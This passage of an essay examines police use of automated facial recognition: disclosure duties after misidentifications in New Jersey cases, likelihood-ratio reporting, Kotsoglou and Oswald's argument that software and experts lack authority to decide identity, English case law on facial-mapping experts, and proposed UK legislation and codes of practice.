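Similar mistakes have led to wrongful arrests, and NACDL (2023), the US association of criminal defence lawyers, describes two. In Nijeer Parks's case, a detective followed up the facial recognition search only by comparing the suspect's photograph with Parks's custody photograph. In Robert Williams's case, detectives showed footage of the crime to a woman who had not witnessed it, and she picked him from a set of photographs. In both cases, the second identification was little more than another comparison of the same pictures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after misidentifications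 by facial recognition.

Arteaga's victory did not help him much. According to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), prosecutors said they could not provide the details, largely because the search had taken place in another state. By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so he could go home to his children. A right to disclosure does little for a defendant if the prosecution cannot obtain the information and he has to stay in jail while his lawyers argue about it.

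The New Jersey courts returned to the issue in the case of Tybear Miles, whom prosecutors accused of a murder in Jersey City in 2021. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched street footage and recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy". He gave police the man's Instagram username, and they searched for the face in the profile picture. One search ranked Miles eighth out of ten, and another returned five pictures of him in the first five places. His sister and former girlfriend later recognised him in footage from about ninety minutes before the shooting, but nobody identified him as the gunman.

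The State of New Jersey argued that the software was irrelevant because the informant would have led officers to these witnesses anyway. The New Jersey Appellate Division (2025) rejected this in a short order, holding that *Arteaga* applied because the police had used the technology. On 24 June 2026, Fasciale, writing for all seven justices of the state's Supreme Court, rejected a "mechanical application" of *Arteaga* and held that a defendant must show a particular need before receiving secret commercial information such as source code. But the prosecution had to identify the software, the database and the operator, provide published error rates, and explain how the police had used the search, including which other faces had matched. He added that in most cases this basic information would be the minimum necessary for a fair trial.

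This is close to Kotsoglou and Oswald's list, which did not mention source code. The ruling does not bind English courts, and it relies partly on New Jersey's broad disclosure rules. It also leaves the trial judge to decide what happens if the prosecution cannot comply, which was the problem in Arteaga's case.

The argument for disclosure is weakest when the other evidence is independent of the search. If a victim names a former colleague as her attacker before the police run any search, the software's error rate hardly matters. The sister's evidence in *Miles* is close to this, since she would recognise her brother whatever the software had found. But she placed him only in a group of people some time before the shooting. Details of the search could still help his lawyers argue that the police settled on him too early.

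### Likelihood ratios instead of identifications

Many forensic statisticians think experts should report a likelihood ratio instead of making an individualisation. The ratio is how many times more probable a finding is if two images show the same person than if they show different people. Jacquet and Champod (2020), in *Automated face recognition in forensic science*, review ways of calculating this ratio from a similarity score.

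The expert collects similarity scores from many pairs of photographs in which both show the same person, and from many pairs that show two different people. Each set of scores gives a curve showing how common each score is. The expert then divides the height of the same-person curve at the case's score by the height of the different-people curve at the same score. The result is the likelihood ratio, which is 500 if the score is 500 times as common among same-person pairs. Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink (2026) report in *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* that the field is moving towards this method, and write that a similarity score on its own is "not forensically meaningful".

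A likelihood ratio does not give the probability that the defendant is the person in the recording. That also depends on the other evidence, which determines the odds before anyone considers the faces:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

*Gaussian Mixture Models of Between-Source Variation for Likelihood Ratio Computation*, a paper on forensic statistics, uses this formula to separate the scientist's task from the court's. The scientist supplies only the likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury considers everything else.

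A calculation that is not in Kotsoglou and Oswald's paper makes their distinction between evidence and proof more precise. Suppose the likelihood ratio is 10,000 and the person in the recording could equally well be any of 100,000 people, including the defendant. The prior odds that it is the defendant are 1 to 99,999, so the posterior odds are about 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. If other evidence had narrowed the pool to 100 people, the same ratio would give a probability of about 99 per cent, even though the faces would be no more alike.

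But the other evidence must be independent of the resemblance. A witness who picks the defendant's photograph because he looks like the robber is relying partly on the same resemblance the software measured. A court that used her choice to narrow the pool and then applied the full likelihood ratio would count some of the evidence twice.

Real likelihood ratios may also be much lower than 10,000. In *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026) reanalysed tests in which trained examiners had compared faces by eye. For one pair of images, 30 of 57 examiners chose "strong support" for the same person, a phrase that some scales equate with a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. The reanalysis gave a ratio of about 27 for that pair, the highest ratio among the test's 20 pairs. In a pool of 100 people, a ratio of 27 gives a probability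 of only about 21 per cent. The test deliberately used difficult pairs, and only eight showed different people, so clearer images might well justify higher ratios. But the finding is a reason to be wary of the kind of verbal opinion the Court of Appeal allowed in *Atkins*.

Reporting a likelihood ratio avoids much of what Kotsoglou and Oswald object to. The expert does not say who is in the picture and needs no threshold, so the manufacturer's preferred balance between false matches and missed matches no longer matters.

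A likelihood ratio does not remove the need for disclosure, because it depends on choices that the defence may want to dispute. The expert must decide which population to use for comparisons between different people, and whether to model the same-person scores on the suspect's own photographs or on other people's. Jacquet and Champod cite a small study of five people in which the two approaches gave the same verbal level of support in only 59.2 per cent of cases on average. A method can also distinguish faces well and still give misleading ratios. In one of their simulated examples, 96.6 per cent of comparisons between different people produced a ratio that favoured their being the same person. Jacquet and Champod recommend published tests of the software, because even its developers cannot fully explain how a modern system processes a face.

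The expert also cannot say what the prior odds are or how high the posterior odds must be before a jury convicts. English jurors are unlikely to use the formula, because the Court of Appeal disapproved of asking them to in *R v Adams* (1996), a case about DNA. They might therefore hear that the likelihood ratio is 10,000 without learning that this could mean a probability of 9 per cent or 99 per cent, depending on the prior odds.

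## Who has the authority to decide

Someone has to decide whether a match justifies an arrest, and later whether the person in a recording is the defendant. In the last part of their paper, Kotsoglou and Oswald argue that neither the software nor an expert may make these decisions. They do not number their premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AFR software produces data, such as a similarity score. It does not produce decisions.
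2. The data leave some doubt about whether two images show the same person.
3. To decide despite that doubt, someone has to judge which mistakes are acceptable, and that is a value judgement.
4. The law gives the power to make this judgement to particular people, such as police officers, judges and jurors.
5. Software and expert witnesses do not have this power, so they may not settle who someone is.

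Kotsoglou and Oswald call the power in step 4 the decision-making prerogative. Kotsoglou had already written about it with Alex Biedermann, of the University of Lausanne's School of Criminal Justice, in *Decisional Dimensions in Expert Witness Testimony* (Biedermann and Kotsoglou 2018). The paper illustrates step 3 with a doctor who thinks a patient may have tuberculosis. The patient mainly wants to know what treatment to have, which depends on the probability of disease and on how bad it would be to treat a healthy person or leave a sick one untreated. Scientists make such choices too. Physicists required a very strict level of statistical significance before they accepted that the Higgs particle exists, and they set that level by convention.

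A forensic examiner who announces an identification makes a value judgement on the court's behalf. Biedermann and Kotsoglou object that examiners have no special knowledge of how bad a false identification would be. Examiners also see less of the case than the jury does and may not realise that they are making this judgement.

Kotsoglou and Oswald fear that officers, judges and jurors could be "reduced to the long arm of the algorithm", a play on "the long arm of the law" that also appears in the paper's title. Officers would still make arrests and juries would still give verdicts, but they would only be carrying out what the software had in effect decided.

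Stoney used the phrase "leap of faith" for the step from a rare resemblance to a unique one. Kotsoglou and Oswald extend it to every decision, including recognising a face, which they say rests on such a leap "rather than valid empirical data". This is an exaggeration, because an officer who knows that 97 matches in 100 are correct has plenty of data and only a small leap to make. Biedermann and Kotsoglou say more carefully that a decision can and should have scientific support, but that evidence alone never determines it. They call the last step an "act of will", a phrase from the legal theorist Hans Kelsen.

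One of the paper's quotations gives its argument little support. Kotsoglou and Oswald quote the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia as writing that statistical evidence "is worlds away from 'significant proof'". Scalia wrote this in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a civil case about sex discrimination. He was dismissing the testimony of a sociologist who could not say how often stereotypes had affected managers' decisions, not making a general point about statistics.

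*O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1997), which Kotsoglou and Oswald do not cite, supports step 4 much better. The House of Lords held that an arresting officer must personally have reasonable grounds for suspicion. The officer may rely on what other people report, but a superior's order to make the arrest is not enough. An officer who receives a match and an instruction to arrest, without knowing why the person is on the watchlist, seems to be in much the same position as an officer who has only a superior's order.

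Biedermann and Kotsoglou accept that step 4 has a limit. They say that whether judges, laypeople or experts decide is a policy choice, and that no scientific principle requires one answer. The choice has changed before. Medieval English jurors were neighbours of the accused and were supposed to know the facts already or find them out themselves.

If the choice is open, Parliament could also give a machine's output decisive weight, and in drink-driving cases it has come close. It set a legal limit for alcohol in the breath, and courts generally have to assume that a driver's level at the time of driving was no lower than the test showed. But Parliament chose that limit openly, whereas a manufacturer or a police force chooses the threshold for a facial recognition match. So the argument shows that software needs legal authority to take over a decision, not that the law should never grant that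 authority.

### May an expert say who is in the picture?

Kotsoglou and Oswald write that an opinion on an ultimate issue is inadmissible unless it comes from the competent authority. An ultimate issue is one the jury has to decide, and their example is the identity of the person in an image. English law did have such a rule. According to the textbook chapter *Evidence of Opinion*, its main purpose was to stop witnesses from taking over the jury's job. A witness could say that A shot B, but not that A killed B, because the jury had to decide whether the shot caused the death.

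The claim was wrong about English law in 2020. In the leading case against it, *Regina v Stockwell*, a robbery case from 1993, the only issue was whether the defendant was the man in the security photographs. He had grown a beard shortly before his arrest, and the robber might have worn a wig and clear spectacles. The prosecution called an expert in "facial mapping", the comparison of facial features between images, who gave his opinion that the defendant was the robber. The Court of Appeal held that the jury could hear this opinion. Jurors could usually compare a clear photograph with an unchanged face themselves, but here they might need help. The Lord Chief Justice, Lord Taylor, regarded the old rule as more a matter of form than of substance, but he required the judge to tell jurors that the expert's opinion did not bind them.

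Later judges disagreed about how much such experts could contribute. In *Regina v Hookway* (1999), the Court of Appeal accepted that facial mapping evidence might be enough on its own for a case to go to the jury. In *Regina v Gray* (2003), it said that, given the state of the evidence, an expert should point out facial characteristics to the jury and "stop there". But in *Regina v Gardner* (2004), it denied that any rule prevented an expert from saying how likely two images were to show the same person.

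In *Atkins and Another v Regina* (2009), the court agreed with *Gardner* and let an expert describe the strength of the support without a database. It reasoned that jurors who hear only a list of similarities cannot judge what those similarities are worth and could easily give them too much weight. The court preferred other safeguards: a second expert, thorough cross-examination, and a careful explanation from the judge that the opinion is subjective.

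The courts have restricted experts more tightly on DNA than on faces, which is rather odd because DNA has the better statistics. Biedermann and Kotsoglou quote a Court of Appeal ruling, *R v Doheny and Adams*, that a DNA expert should not be asked how likely it is that the defendant left the stain. *Legal obligations*, the Forensic Science Regulator's guide for expert witnesses, cites the same ruling for the duty not to assume the role of the jury, and *Stockwell* on how far an expert may comment on the ultimate issue. Kotsoglou and Oswald's claim is close to the law on DNA but not to the law on faces.

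The argument from authority can still hold despite this mistake, because it needs only the weaker premise that an expert's opinion does not bind the people who decide. English law accepts that premise, and the Crown Prosecution Service's *Expert Evidence* gives prosecutors the same advice. But a right to reject an opinion is of little use to jurors who cannot assess it, especially if it is the main evidence against the defendant. Disclosing error rates and other candidate matches would protect jurors' authority better than banning the opinion.

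*Stockwell* also does not require a court to accept the software's output. The judges in *Atkins* wanted courts to check that expert evidence comes from specialised experience, knowledge or study. Someone who only reads out a similarity score, and who knows as little about the program as the analyst in the Lynch case, cannot offer such evidence.

### Does it take a human eye?

Kotsoglou and Oswald also argue that a "human eye" has to decide whether a match is valid, because even simple real-life tasks such as recognising a face are "analytically intractable". They cite the philosopher Christopher Cherniak to support the claim that listing every relevant combination of facts would strain even a supercomputer.

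The conclusion does not follow, because software can compare two faces without listing every possible combination. It approximates, as people do. If the difficulty of an exact solution ruled out software, it would also rule out police officers.

People are also not very good at matching faces they do not know. In a 2014 experiment, David White and colleagues asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else, and in a further test they did no better than students. A police officer on the street has to make a similar comparison after an automated match.

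P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues compared people with software in 2018, using 20 difficult pairs of photographs. They measured how often a participant rated a pair showing the same person above a pair showing different people. Guessing gives a score of 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1.

| Group | Median score |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.68 |
| Super-recognisers (people with exceptional ability) | 0.83 |
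| Trained forensic face examiners | 0.93 |
| Best of four algorithms, from 2017 | 0.96 |

The best software had already caught up with trained examiners before Kotsoglou and Oswald wrote their paper. The study also gives some support to keeping a person involved, since one examiner combined with the best algorithm did better than two examiners combined. But the examiners were trained specialists, unlike most officers.

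Some police officers are much better than others at recognising faces. In *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, Ramon and Vowels (2026) tested volunteers from the Berlin police on real police images. Of the 270 officers who finished every test, 68 met the laboratory criteria for super-recognisers. As a group, these 68 did better than the others on all five police tests. Their advantage was modest on some tests and large on the one whose result was hardest to explain by chance. The laboratory criteria were less reliable for identifying which individual officers would do well. Ramon and Vowels say it is still unknown how super-recognisers compare with software, and that earlier studies found software could either improve ordinary people's judgements or bias them.

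The Met's low rate of false matches in 2026 suggests that good software now rarely makes them in live use. The rate can't be compared directly with officers' performance, because officers see only the pairs the software has already picked out as similar. Still, the evidence makes it hard to argue that only a human can recognise a face.

The argument about authority does not depend on that claim. Better software reduces the doubt in step 2, but it does not determine how much doubt is acceptable before an arrest or a conviction, or change who has the legal power to decide. An officer can also find out things that are not in either image. For example, a conversation or a document might distinguish identical twins, which no comparison of faces can reliably do.

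Without the claim, however, the officer's job looks different. If the software compares faces more accurately than an officer does, a quick second look may add little and may lead the officer to reject correct matches. The officer is more useful in asking why the police want this person, whether that reason justifies a stop, and whether there is an innocent explanation. An officer who relies on the software for the comparison but answers these questions personally has still exercised the decision-making prerogative.

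### Codes of practice

Kotsoglou and Oswald call for an urgent discussion of safeguards, and suggest clear codes of practice for specific kinds of decision, with strict oversight and regulation. A code for stops would have to cover what an officer may do after a match, and one for trials what the prosecution must tell the defence. Both should also address the acceptable balance between false matches and missed matches, so that a manufacturer's default setting does not determine it.

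Kotsoglou and Oswald contrast this with the High Court's view in Bridges that legislation need not define when the police may use AFR. The two positions are partly compatible, because a code can be more flexible than an Act of Parliament, and neither the High Court nor the Court of Appeal ruled on what the police may do after a match.

Police in England and Wales have had national guidance since 2022, when the College of Policing published *Live facial recognition*. The College's *Terminology* calls an officer's assessment of a match "adjudication". The officer considers factors related to the person, the system and the surroundings, then decides whether to "engage further". This definition protects the officer's authority to decide, as Kotsoglou and Oswald wanted, but "engage" could mean anything from greeting someone to arresting them. For the legal limits, officers must turn to PACE, which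 the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* lists among the laws that forces must obey when using LFR.

The government now plans to legislate. It held a consultation from December 2025 to February 2026 and published its response on 4 November. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), ministers propose a statutory framework with "specific powers and obligations" for the police and other public bodies that use these technologies. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing overseers. The proposal goes well beyond what the High Court thought necessary, and its general form is close to Kotsoglou and Oswald's remedy.

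In the accompanying announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office proposes letting police use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area, which is not a demanding test in a large city. Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, sex and race. The government would write a statutory code of practice in consultation with the new body, which could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force that broke the rules.

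The announcement does not mention what a match permits an officer to do, or what the defence must receive. An example it gives from the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival shows why the first omission matters. Police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven whom they found in breach of court orders or of the duty to keep the police informed. The Home Office presents this as a success but does not explain what power officers used to stop the other 79, or whether they could have walked away.

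William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of biometrics and public cameras. He welcomed the plan on 17 November in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He had seen forces use LFR in different ways and hoped for consistent national standards. But he said the response lacked detail on several points, including how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and which safeguards would be in the Act itself and which only in the code. His questions concerned regulation of the technology as a whole, and he did not ask about the power to stop someone or about disclosure at trial.

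The measures are due to form part of a Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when Webster wrote. On 25 November MPs on the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into the use and benefits of police technology (Home Affairs Committee, *New inquiry*, 2026).

How people can enforce the new code will matter as much as what is in it. An injunction against a police force may prevent future mistakes, but it does little for a defendant whom the police have already identified. The existing PACE codes are a useful model. If officers breach one, the trial judge can take that into account and exclude evidence under section 78 of the Act if admitting it would make the proceedings too unfair. Parliament could give a code on facial recognition the same effect, so that a court could consider a bad stop or an undisclosed search in the case of the person it affected.
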